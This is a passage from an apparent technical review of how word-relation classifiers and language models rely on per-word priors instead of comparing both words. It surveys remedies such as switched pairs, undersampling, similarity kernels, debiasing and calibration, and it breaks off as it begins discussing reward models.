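Santus and colleagues retrained ROOT9, the random forest that had accepted up to 100% of switched pairs. The original data had 3,200 pairs in each of three classes: hypernyms, members of the same category, and random pairs. They added 3,200 switched pairs labelled as random and repeated the cross-validation. The F1 fell from 90.7% to 84%. The forest labelled 576 of the 6,400 pairs in the enlarged random class as hypernyms, so it accepted at most 18% of the switched pairs.

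The fall in F1 overstates how much retraining hurt performance, because the two scores come from different tests. A quarter of the pairs in the second test were switched pairs, which are much harder to classify than the rest. Santus and colleagues didn't report the retrained forest's score on the original 9,600 pairs, which would have been a proper comparison. In their paper on ROOT13, the earlier version, they wrote that the same retraining removed the effect "without any sensible loss in accuracy", but gave no figures. Both accounts could be right if the ROOT13 remark refers to the original kinds of pair.

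The F1 of 84% does suggest that the forest learned to compare the words to some extent. If it had treated true and switched pairs alike and made no other mistakes, half of the pairs it accepted would have been false, and its F1 would have been at most about 78% under any of the usual ways of averaging over the three classes. To score higher, it had to separate some switched pairs from true ones, presumably by the overlap between the two words' contexts, its only feature that depends on both words. Overlap shows that two words are related but not how, so the retrained forest may have partly learned to detect relatedness.

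### Reversed and shuffled pairs

Vylomova and colleagues added two false pairs for every true one. The first reversed the words, so that (dog, animal) gave (animal, dog). The second replaced one word with a word from another pair of the same relation, which could give (rifle, animal). They then repeated their test on related and random pairs, with these results for six of the relations:

| Relation | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
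|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Whole and part | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Object and action | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Collective noun | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Verb and third-person form | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Verb and past tense | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

For every 100 true whole-part pairs, the first classifier found 96 and wrongly accepted about 640 other pairs. The retrained one found 84 and wrongly accepted about 4. The starting precision of 0.13 is doubtful, but even if the true figure was somewhat higher, precision still improved greatly.

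The effect on performance varied a lot between relations. The classifier for collective nouns lost almost half of its recall, and its F1 rose only from 0.55 to 0.57. It still accepted (herd, horses) but now rejected (run, salmon) and (party, jays). For hypernyms, F1 fell slightly, from 0.93 to 0.91. Precision against random pairs was already high, so the test could show little improvement from the change.

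When training and test pairs shared no words, the retrained classifiers lost little precision, even with five random pairs for every original test pair. Their recall was much lower than that of the classifiers trained without the added false pairs, but at this ratio they still had the higher F1. Retraining therefore helps more when a program searches open text, where many pairs are unrelated, than when it sorts a short list of likely candidates.

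### Does this teach the relation?

Adding one shuffled pair per true pair lowers the prior for "animal" as y to about 0.5. A classifier that relied only on that prior would score (dog, animal) and (rifle, animal) the same, and might reject both more often. If so, it would make fewer false positives and find fewer true pairs, as in the table. Vylomova and colleagues tested only on random pairs, so their figures can't show whether the classifier recognizes the relation better or just rejects more pairs.

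The classifiers used a non-linear kernel on the difference between the two word vectors. This kernel can respond to how far apart the vectors are, so the classifiers could have compared the words.

ROOT09 gives clearer evidence because its training and test data both contain switched pairs. On ROOT09, Shwartz and Dagan's network with a hidden layer did much better on hypernyms than their linear classifier, which had little else to use once it could no longer rely on per-word priors. Gupta and colleagues' network also clearly beat their linear classifier when both were trained on names paired with wrong categories.

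Switched pairs remove the benefit of relying on per-word priors, but a classifier learns the relation from them only if it can compare the two words and its input contains enough information to do so. A linear classifier on concatenated word vectors can't make this comparison, so switched pairs mainly reveal its reliance on priors.

### Fewer true pairs for common categories

Another way to change the data is to limit how often each category word appears. In *Undersampling Improves Hypernymy Prototypicality Learning*, Washio and Kato trace the classifiers' reliance on the category word to the structure of resources like WordNet, where a category has many members but a noun has only a few direct categories. Category words therefore repeat more often than instance words, and the repeated words dominate what the classifier learns. In the true pairs of LEDS, a category word appears 3.4 times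 on average and up to 60 times, while an instance word appears 1.2 times on average and at most 4 times.

Their method caps the number of times each category word appears at the 75th percentile for all category words. If the cap is four, the method keeps four randomly chosen true pairs with "animal" and drops the rest. Here are the F1 scores of logistic regression on joined vectors. EVALution is another dataset of word relations.

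| Dataset | Random split, before | Random split, after | Lexical split, before | Lexical split, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperLex | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.649 | 0.702 |
| EVALution | 0.585 | 0.556 | 0.526 | 0.556 |
| LEDS | 0.794 | 0.790 | 0.699 | 0.733 |

The method improves performance on new words but slightly reduces it on familiar ones, where memorised priors were useful. On HyperLex and EVALution, it also made the classifier weight the two words more evenly. The score is still additive, so the gain comes from recognising unfamiliar category words better rather than from matching x with y.

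On LEDS, the method reversed the prior instead of removing it. The correlation between how common a category word was in true pairs and how high it scored went from 0.71 to −0.55. The method had removed most of the true pairs with common category words but left the shuffled false ones, so these words became a sign of a false pair. Removing a prior requires balancing the true and false pairs for each word.

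### Putting similarity into the classifier

If an additive score can't compare x with y, one can add a term that does. Levy and colleagues designed a kernel for this purpose. For a test pair (x, y) and a training pair (xₛ, yₛ), it is

K = (x · y × xₛ · yₛ)^(α/2) × (x · xₛ × y · yₛ)^((1 − α)/2)

The first factor is large only if the words within each pair are similar. The second is large only if the two x words are similar to each other and so are the two y words. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, determines how much each factor counts.

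Suppose the training pair is (dog, animal), its two words have a similarity of 0.6, and α is 0.5. If cat has a similarity of 0.6 to animal and 0.8 to dog, the kernel for (cat, animal) is (0.36)^0.25 × (0.8)^0.25, or about 0.73. If rifle has a similarity of 0.05 to animal and 0.1 to dog, the kernel for (rifle, animal) is about 0.23. The two test pairs no longer score equally just because both contain "animal".

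Levy and colleagues also tried a standard non-linear kernel, the radial basis function (RBF), on the difference between the vectors. It depends on the distance between two differences, and x · y appears when one expands that distance. With these two kernels, the slope of match error against recall fell from 0.935 to 0.618. The F1 scores, with no shared words between training and test pairs, changed less:

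| Dataset | Better linear kernel | RBF on differences | Similarity kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 0.665 | 0.636 | 0.687 |
| LEDS | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.859 |
| Turney | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.641 |
| Kotlerman | 0.367 | 0.407 | 0.332 |
| Levy 2014 | 0.229 | 0.252 | 0.244 |

Levy and colleagues called the improvement incremental and attributed part of it to non-linearity in general, but their F1 scores are a poor measure of this remedy. Most false pairs in LEDS join an instance to the wrong category, and the similarity kernel gained nine points there. False pairs in BLESS rarely do, so F1 on that dataset barely rises when a classifier stops accepting pairs like (rifle, animal). The slope is the better measure, and it shows a real but partial improvement.

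The similarity kernel lost more than five points on the Turney dataset, which includes pairs like (coat, warmth). A classifier that relies on related words having similar vectors may do badly on relations between unlike things.

A simpler option is to multiply the two vectors entry by entry and append the result to the input. For (2, 1) and (3, 5), the product is (6, 5). A linear classifier with a weight of 1 on each entry of the product would compute 11, the dot product of the two vectors. Training can give more weight to the entries that matter. *RelBERT* (2023), which learns vectors for relations from a language model, includes this product in its baselines because earlier work found that it improved the classification of word relations. The product is the same in either order, so the classifier still needs the separate vectors to tell which word is the category.

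Another approach is to train a network that transforms general-purpose word vectors for this task. Rei, Gerz and Vulić (2018) did this in *Scoring Lexical Entailment with a Supervised Directional Similarity Network* and raised the best score on HyperLex by about 25%. HyperLex contains pairs like (plant, animal), but the overall score can rise substantially without an improvement on those pairs.

### Roller and Erk's combined model

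Roller and Erk kept the single-word scores and added similarity to them. They start with a linear classifier on the joined vectors and take the half of its weights that applies to y. This is a direction p in the vector space that points towards category words. The model then works as follows:

1. For each pair, compute four numbers: x · y, y · p, x · p, and (y − x) · p.
2. Remove the direction p from every word vector, and rescale the vectors to length 1.
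3. Train a new linear classifier on the changed vectors, which gives a new direction p, and compute the four numbers again.
4. After up to six rounds, give all the numbers to a non-linear classifier, which makes the decision.

Removing a direction p of length 1 from a vector v means subtracting (v · p)p. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and p is (1, 0), this leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling to length 1. The next classifier can't use the same signal, so it has to use a different one. On BLESS, the first direction lay near contexts like "such as submarine" and the second near contexts like "including animal". By the fourth round, the nearest contexts included "victorious" and had no obvious connection with categories.

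The final classifier can combine the numbers in a way an additive score can't. It can accept (cat, animal) because the words are similar, "animal" looks like a category and "cat" doesn't, and reject (rifle, animal) because the words aren't similar. These are the F1 scores when training and test pairs share no words. The similarity kernel comes from Levy and colleagues.

| Model | LEDS | BLESS | Levy 2014 | Turney |
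|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.787 | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.676 |
| Joined vectors, linear | 0.794 | 0.612 | 0.218 | 0.693 |
| Similarity kernel | 0.893 | 0.488 | 0.224 | 0.707 |
| Combined model | 0.901 | 0.631 | 0.260 | 0.697 |

The similarity kernel does well on LEDS and badly on BLESS, while the linear classifier does the reverse. On each dataset, the combined model does about as well as the better of the two. Its margin on BLESS is small, and a linear classifier on joined vectors, differences and squared differences also reached 0.631 there.

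Roller and Erk then removed each kind of number in turn. The table shows how much the F1 fell on the pairs they used for tuning:

| Removed | LEDS | BLESS | Levy 2014 | Turney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, x · y | 0.099 | 0.061 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| Single-word scores, y · p and x · p | −0.008 | 0.136 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| Their difference, (y − x) · p | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.001 |

On LEDS, the single-word scores slightly hurt the model, because the same category words appear in true and false pairs. On BLESS, these scores mattered more than twice as much as similarity. The second row probably understates their importance, because removing the two scores still left the model with the difference between them.

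This model therefore still uses per-word priors where they improve accuracy on the dataset, but similarity can override them. That may be appropriate when new pairs are of the same kind as those in training, but Roller and Erk did not run a switched-pair test, so the model's match error is unknown. The twelvefold difference in similarity between (cat, animal) and (rifle, animal) in the earlier example was invented. Real vectors will often separate such pairs less clearly, and a pair like (salmon, bird) less clearly still.

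### Text that links the two words

Word vectors describe x and y separately, whereas the phrases that connect the two words in text are evidence about the pair. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* introduced HypeNET, a model that learns from these phrases. It finds the grammatical path between the two words, such as "X is a Y", in every Wikipedia sentence that contains both. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, turns each path into a vector, and the model averages these vectors with more weight on common paths. The combined version of HypeNET joins this average to the vectors of x and y.

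Its decision layer is linear, so the score has the form

s(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(paths between x and y)

The first two terms can still encode per-word priors. The third depends on both words together, so it can be high for (dog, animal) and low for (rifle, animal).

Shwartz and Dagan extended the model to several relations, and tested it on BLESS and on ROOT09. The scores are F1, averaged over the relations in each dataset:

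| Input | BLESS | ROOT09 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting phrases | 0.755 | 0.788 |
| Word vectors, linear | 0.811 | 0.646 |
| Word vectors, one hidden layer | 0.889 | 0.716 |
| Word vectors and phrases | 0.893 | 0.813 |

On BLESS, the phrases add almost nothing to what the network gets from word vectors. On ROOT09, which includes switched pairs, they do better than either classifier on word vectors and add about ten points to the network's score. For hypernyms alone, phrases had an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.45 for the network and 0.25 for the linear classifier. This is among the best evidence for any remedy, because the phrases help most on the dataset where single words are misleading.

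Path-based models cover fewer word pairs, because two words that never occur in the same sentence have no path between them. HypeNET's own dataset hides this limitation, since it includes only pairs with at least two different paths in Wikipedia. Even so, when the researchers checked 50 true pairs that the model had rejected, 80% had occurred together fewer than 25 times, while the true pairs it accepted had occurred together about 100 times on average. One clear sentence can still be enough, because the model averages over paths, and Shwartz and Dagan found that it often recognised pairs with rare words, such as (mastodon, proboscidean).

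For a pair with no paths, the combined score depends only on a(x) and b(y). Wrong pairs like (rifle, animal) are less likely than true ones to appear together in a sentence that states a relation. A program that builds a taxonomy would have to score many such pairs, and it could again rely on per-word priors unless its training data also included pairs without paths.

*Filling Missing Paths* (2018) models which paths go with which word pairs, so that a classifier has some path information for pairs that the text never connects. Other methods learn a vector for each word pair. *Relational Word Embeddings* (2019) describes one that averages the vectors of the words in sentences containing both words of the pair, so the two words must still occur together in the text. Another method, Pair2Vec, trains a network to predict a pair's vector from the two word vectors, so it can in principle handle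 pairs that never occur together.

But for a new pair, Pair2Vec takes two separate word vectors as input, just as the earlier classifiers do. It learned how to combine them from a large amount of text instead of a few thousand labelled pairs, which may well help. It still has to infer the relation for (rifle, animal) from what it learned about other pairs.

### Training against a biased model

The remaining methods change how a model trains and apply to many tasks. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe one that uses a deliberately biased model to absorb the shortcut:

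1. Train a bias model on only the misleading part of the input. For word pairs, this could be y alone.
2. Fix the bias model. For each training example, multiply its probability for each label by the main model's probability for that label, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Compute the loss from this combined prediction, but adjust only the main model.
4. After training, discard the bias model and use the main model alone.

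Clark and colleagues call this the bias product, a form of "product of experts". Suppose "animal" appears in 90 true and 10 false training pairs. The bias model gives each pair a 0.90 probability of being true. The main model starts at 0.50, so the combined probability is also 0.90. At that value the gradients from the true and false pairs cancel out, as they do at the end of ordinary training, so training doesn't push the main model to raise its score for "animal". A feature that separates the true pairs from the false ones still gets a large gradient.

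If training succeeds completely, the main model's score for a pair is

log [P(x | y, true) / P(x | y, false)]

For (rifle, animal), this compares how common "rifle" is among the true pairs with "animal" to how common it is among the false ones, which is the comparison the classifier should have made.

The formula also shows that the method needs both true and false training pairs for a word like "animal". If every pair with "animal" is true, the bias model is already almost certain of the label, so those pairs barely change the main model. Clark and colleagues note that the method effectively reduces the amount of training data, because the main model learns little from examples that the bias model gets right. An additive main model couldn't represent the answer even if it had both kinds of pairs. The method therefore couldn't help much on a dataset like BLESS without added switched pairs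 and a non-linear classifier.

Clark and colleagues tested it on sentences, questions and pictures. In the experiment closest to per-word priors, they added a token to each hypothesis in MultiNLI that matched the right label 80% of the time in training. In one test the token was random, and in the other it was still right 80% of the time. They also used VQA-CP, where the usual answers to each kind of question change between training and test, and HANS, in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but often doesn't entail it. These are the accuracies in per cent:

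| Method | Token random | Token still useful | VQA-CP | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4 | 86.5 | 39.2 | 62.4 | 84.2 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 | 82.7 | 40.1 | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| Bias product | 76.3 | 81.3 | 39.9 | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| Learned mix | 76.3 | 81.4 | 48.7 | 64.0 | 84.3 |
| Learned mix with penalty | 76.8 | 77.7 | 52.1 | 66.2 | 84.0 |

Reweighting gives less weight to examples that the bias model gets right. With the learned mix, the main model adjusts how much the bias model's prediction counts for each example. The main model can then learn to ignore the bias model and use the shortcut itself. The penalty discourages this.

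With the planted token, a model trained without any bias reached 78.9%. The bias product therefore recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy, but it scored five points lower where the token was still useful. On VQA-CP it gained less than one point, while the learned mix with the penalty gained almost 13. Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test sets, so the learned mix's scores are probably too high. A model can also do well on VQA-CP by avoiding the usual answers, without using the picture better.

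The method requires knowing which part of the input is misleading. For word pairs this is easy, since y is an obvious candidate. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes the requirement by using a weak general model as the bias model, assuming it will learn the shortcuts on its own.

Later comparisons show similar gains and losses. *DBR* (2025) collects results in which reweighting raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.6% and lowered it on MultiNLI from 84.5% to 81.4%. Both changes were larger for a model that detects whether two questions mean the same thing. Its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 57.4% on PAWS, where the questions share most of their words but may differ in meaning, and fell from 91.0% to 85.2% on ordinary question pairs.

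*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that accuracy on SNLI barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. This is weak evidence because the paper includes no test on shifted data and gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in another.

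### Protecting the worst group

Another approach divides the training data into groups and trains the model to improve on the group where it does worst. With word pairs, one could form four groups by whether y is a category word and whether the pair is true. A classifier that relies on the prior does badly on false pairs where y is a category word, such as (rifle, animal), even if its average accuracy is high.

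Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, a method known as Group DRO. On its own, this failed with large networks, because they can fit every training example, including the rare ones, so even the worst group has almost no training loss to reduce. Combining it with strong limits on the weights or early stopping raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks.

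Group DRO needs a group label for each training example. A method called Just Train Twice avoids this by training one model, finding its mistakes, and giving those examples more weight in a second round. AFR, another method that works without group labels, changes the weights of examples in a similar way. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) compares them with ordinary training on MultiNLI and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not:

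| Method | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.1 | 68.1 | 92.3 | 57.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| AFR | 81.4 | 73.4 | 89.8 | 68.7 |

The worst group gained about five points on MultiNLI and about twelve on CivilComments, and the average fell by between 0.7 and 3.5 points.

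Other recent results are less favourable. *RobustDebias* (2026), a study of social bias in language models, found that worst-group methods don't remove a bias unless they have specific information about it, and that their results vary considerably between datasets. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several methods on small image datasets with very strong shortcuts. They note that ordinary training sometimes did as well as the special methods in earlier benchmarks. In their own tests, the need for group labels was a serious obstacle, and the validation sets had too few examples from the rare groups to choose settings reliably.

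These obstacles are smaller for word pairs, because a short program can sort pairs by y and label and produce as many switched pairs as needed. *UNMASK* (2026) does something similar for text classifiers. It groups examples by label and by whether a suspect feature is present, then samples the groups to equal size, with no human annotation.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the most consistent method in Delzer and Bender's comparison, adds altered images to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the label. A program creates each one by finding a small change to an existing image that would reverse the model's decision. Replacing "dog" with "rifle" in (dog, animal) and labelling the new pair false is much the same idea, but the right label is far easier to supply for words than for images.

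### Correcting the prior afterwards

It may be possible to correct a model's scores without changing its training. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) argues that ordinary training fits a model's predictions to how common the positive label is in each group, just as a word-pair classifier fits its predictions to the prior for each word. In the paper's example, many patients in the training X-rays had both a collapsed lung and a chest drain. On a test set where the two no longer went together, an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.23, far worse than guessing. Adjusting its scores after training, as if a collapsed lung were equally common with and without a drain, improved the results substantially. On one of the datasets, this did better than every method that changed the training.

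For "animal", with a prior of 0.90, the equivalent correction would subtract log 9, or about 2.2, from the score of every pair that ends in "animal". This can fix a network that has learned something about the match but gives the prior more weight, though not an additive classifier, because subtracting a number for each y still leaves a score of the form a(x) + b(y). The scores of (dog, animal) and (rifle, animal) fall by exactly the same amount.

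## Do today's language models judge the relation or the single word?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far start from one fixed vector per word. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, processes both words together and adjusts each word's vector based on the other. "Animal" can therefore have one vector next to "dog" and another next to "rifle", so the limit on additive scores no longer applies.

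The adjustment comes from a mechanism called attention. The network multiplies one word's vector by a matrix W₁ and the other's by a matrix W₂, then takes the dot product of the results:

attention score = (W₁y) · (W₂x)

The score is a weighted sum of products, each of one entry of x and one entry of y. If both matrices leave the vectors unchanged, the score is x · y, which a linear classifier on joined vectors can't compute. The score determines how much of x's information the network mixes into the vector for y.

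But a model that can compare two words may not do so, as happened with Santus and colleagues' random forest. If nearly every training pair with "animal" is true, a transformer can fit those pairs by giving "animal" a high score and ignoring the other word.

### Fine-tuned models on word pairs

RelBERT is a general language model fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled examples of one task, to represent relations. It puts the two words into a sentence template and turns the model's output into a vector for the pair. Unlike HypeNET, it doesn't need a real sentence that contains both words.

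In *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), classifiers that used RelBERT's vectors beat those that used word vectors on every dataset of word relations except BLESS and one other, where all the methods scored about the same. The tie on BLESS means little, since a classifier can reach an F1 of 0.96 there from y alone. ROOT09 is more informative because its false pairs include switched ones. The larger version of RelBERT scored best on it, which suggests that the classifier does compare the two words. However, the reported F1 combines all kinds of pairs, so it doesn't show how many switched pairs the classifier accepted.

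Results were less impressive on CogALex-V, a shared task whose organisers tried to rule out lexical memorization and included a very large number of random pairs. *KEML* (2020) reports a hypernym F1 of 0.532 for a classifier built on BERT, an early transformer, and 0.526 for Shwartz and Dagan's older method, which combines word vectors with connecting phrases. Averaged over four relations, the scores were 0.464 and 0.445. Reading both words together helped very little on this test, although BERT is much smaller than current models.

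A lexical split is also a weaker safeguard with language models. Keeping "animal" out of the labelled training pairs stops the model from memorising a label for it. But the word is common in ordinary text, so the model may already have learned there that "animal" is a category word.

### Shopping at IKEA and going to IKEA

Li and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference*, studied a closely related problem with phrases instead of nouns. "John shopped in IKEA" implies "John went to IKEA", but not the reverse. Their data had four kinds of pair:

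- one-way inferences in the right direction, from "shopped in" to "went to"
- the same pairs reversed
- paraphrases, such as "arrived at" and "got to"
- unrelated phrases, such as "shopped in" and "fell ill in"

They fine-tuned RoBERTa on different combinations of these. The directional task was to separate the first kind from the second, and the symmetric task was to separate paraphrases from unrelated phrases. The scores measure how well the model ranked the pairs, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

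| Trained on | Directional test | Symmetric test | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional pairs | 82.9 | 9.9 | 24.7 |
| Symmetric pairs | 0.2 | 79.1 | 61.3 |
| All pairs | 46.4 | 84.8 | 77.7 |

The 82.9 is high, but a model trained on the directional pairs still scored 48.9 when Li and colleagues replaced every first sentence with the word "true". This is probably because the false pairs are the true ones reversed. The more general phrase comes second only in true pairs, so a model can learn to accept any pair that ends in a general phrase. The reversed pairs in LEDS contain the same cue.

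The other results also suggest that the model learned little about direction. After training on directional pairs, it did badly on everything else. It scored 26.9 on another test, which required telling paraphrases from one-way inferences. Presenting each pair in both orders at once, so that the order carried no information, lowered the score only to 19.8.

On the symmetric task, however, the full model scored 79.1, while the version without the first sentence scored below 29, more than 20 points lower than on the directional task. RoBERTa therefore did compare the two phrases when deciding whether they were related, but it was much worse at deciding which one implied the other. A classifier like this would do well on switched pairs like (rifle, animal) and badly on reversed pairs like (animal, dog).

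Li and colleagues are cautious about how far their findings extend. Subtracting one of their scores from another doesn't isolate the model's real skill. They also used a small version of RoBERTa for most of the experiments and had only 251 training pairs of each directional kind.

### Conclusions that the model already believes

A prompted model receives its task as text and gets no further training. Apart from any examples in the prompt, it has no labelled data from which to learn per-word priors, but it does retain what it learned from text in its original training, called pretraining.

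McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether this knowledge leads models to ignore the premise. They used three large models of the time: LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. Each prompt contained four worked examples. The test had these steps:

1. Take a true inference, such as from "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" to "George Bush is a politician from Texas".
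2. Replace the verb phrase in the premise with a random one that suits the same kinds of names, which gives "George Bush resided in Texas".
3. Label the new pair false, since the conclusion no longer follows.
4. Ask the model separately whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown.
5. Compare how often the model accepts the new pair when it considers the conclusion true and when it doesn't.

This is a switched pair made of sentences, because the second sentence stays the same but the first no longer supports it. LLaMA was 1.9 times, GPT-3.5 2.2 times and PaLM 2.0 times as likely to accept the false inference if it already classified the conclusion as true. Memory therefore influenced the answers but did not fully determine them, since a model that relied only on memory would accept all such conclusions and no others. Some of the labels are also wrong, because 9.6% of the new pairs were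 true inferences when McKenna and colleagues checked them by hand.

A second experiment kept the logic and changed the names. "India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice", and this remains so for any country and any food. The table shows the percentage of true inferences that each model accepted:

| Names | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders, like "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
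| Rare real names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common real names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

GPT-3.5's score fell by 37 points when common names replaced the original ones. McKenna and colleagues concluded that the models use names to look up remembered statements. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered changed little.

The size of the effect depends on the test. On the directional pairs, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when the answer suggested by memory was right and 10.8 when it was wrong, on the scale from guessing to perfect that Li and colleagues used. On an older and more general set of inferences, PaLM's score fell only from 87.1 to 83.4.

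### An additive rule in a large model

McKenna and colleagues found another bias, closer to the word-pair problem. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, so a model can guess that an inference holds when the phrase in the premise is rarer than the phrase in the conclusion. With random premises and placeholder names, the three models were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to accept a pair that fitted this pattern as one that went against it.

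The frequency rule needs no interaction term because it scores each phrase separately and adds the scores. If f is how often a phrase occurs in text, the rule accepts a pair when log f(conclusion) − log f(premise) is large enough. It would accept (rifle, animal) if "rifle" is much rarer than "animal", even though a rifle is not an animal. These models could compute interactions between phrases, but they still partly followed a rule that a linear classifier could represent.

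### How a prior from text differs from a prior from labels

A per-word prior like the one for "animal" in BLESS comes from the choice of false pairs, so adding other false pairs can remove it. A prior from pretraining depends on what people write, so rebalancing a test set doesn't change that prior, but it can stop the prior from raising the model's score.

The two priors also differ in scope, because a pair classifier stores a label tendency for one word in one slot, while a language model can remember a whole statement, such as "Google owns YouTube". Using that memory is a shortcut when the task is to judge whether a conclusion follows from a premise, since it doesn't matter whether the conclusion is true. But it is the correct method for judging whether a dog is an animal, and remembering that dogs are animals doesn't support the claim that a rifle is an animal. Memory of whole pairs depends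 on x and y together, so it would help a model reject switched pairs.

For this reason, the random-premise results don't predict how a language model would handle (rifle, animal). McKenna and colleagues re-paired sentences, not nouns, so their ratios are not match errors for category words. The high match errors of classifiers from the 2010s also can't replace a measurement on current models, which take different input and learned differently.

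### Smaller effects in newer models

Several recent studies test the same conflict between belief and logic, but none repeats the random-premise design. Most use syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises. For example, "All mammals can fly, all dogs are mammals, so all dogs can fly" is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion, while "All dogs are animals, some animals bark, so some dogs bark" is invalid but has a believable one. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) summarises earlier studies, which found that models favour believable conclusions whether or not they are valid.

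*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares accuracy on syllogisms where logic and belief agree with accuracy on those where they conflict. These are 7 of the 14 models, in per cent:

| Model | Logic and belief agree | They conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 |
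| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.0 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 |

The smallest Llama model did worse than guessing when the two conflicted, so it was mostly judging the conclusion alone. The effect had almost disappeared in the best models of 2025. Size doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-OSS-20B has far fewer parameters than Llama 3.3 70B. Training a model to reason step by step doesn't guarantee success, as the result for Qwen3-Next Thinking shows.

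A near-perfect score also leaves little room for a gap to show. These syllogisms may have become too easy for the strongest models, which could still rely on belief in longer or less tidy arguments.

*MemoReason* (2026) is closer to McKenna and colleagues' experiment with names. It gives models reasoning tasks about well-known people and things, then the same tasks with fictitious ones. It concludes that direct recall of facts is not the main way memory biases recent models. This is evidence against the idea that they mostly recall the answer instead of reasoning, though it doesn't rule out subtler influences.

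Test makers have also begun to control for belief from the start. A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, used 960 syllogisms in four balanced groups, so that a believable conclusion was no more likely to be valid than an unbelievable one. It scored systems by this formula, as *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

The content effect (CE) measures how much believability changes a system's accuracy. A system's score equals its accuracy if it has no content effect and is lower otherwise. An equivalent score for word pairs would combine F1 with match error.

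### When a prompted model prefers one label

A prompted model can also favour an answer regardless of either input. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three causes that Zhao and colleagues identified in 2021. The model may prefer the label most frequent in the prompt's examples, the label of the last few examples, or a label that is a common word in general text. The paper adds a fourth cause, label length, which matters when labels differ in their number of tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text).

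The usual way to measure this bias is to give the model an empty input such as "N/A" and see which label it prefers. Contextual calibration then divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 for "N/A", 0.95 for (dog, animal) and 0.70 for (rifle, animal):

| Pair | "Yes" before | "Yes" after |
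|---|---|---|
| (dog, animal) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| (rifle, animal) | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The model wrongly accepted (rifle, animal) before the correction and rejected it afterwards. But the correction works here only because the model had already given the two pairs different probabilities. It subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every pair, which is equivalent to moving the threshold. It leaves the per-word prior for "animal" unchanged, and a model that gave both pairs 0.95 would still accept both. Replacing only x with "N/A", and asking whether N/A is an animal, would come closer to measuring that prior.

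*TriCalRAG* (2026) describes batch calibration, which uses the model's average prediction over a set of unlabelled inputs instead of its prediction for an empty input. This avoids asking the model to classify nothing, but it treats any imbalance in the average as bias. On the BLESS nouns, where only 9% of the pairs are true, correcting towards an even split would produce many false positives.

Both methods assume that the bias stays the same from one input to the next. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the bias changes when the prompt contains different examples for each question, and that re-estimating it each time takes a lot of computation. Some researchers now use the corrections mainly for diagnosis. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), for instance, treats batch calibration as a way to locate the bias rather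 than a practical fix.

### Do reward models read the question?

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. The reward model receives both a question and an answer, so it could take a shortcut like a word-pair classifier's and score the answer without using the question.

The usual training method even allows this. People choose the better of two answers to the same question, and training fits the scores s₁ and s₂ to the formula

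P(answer 1 is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

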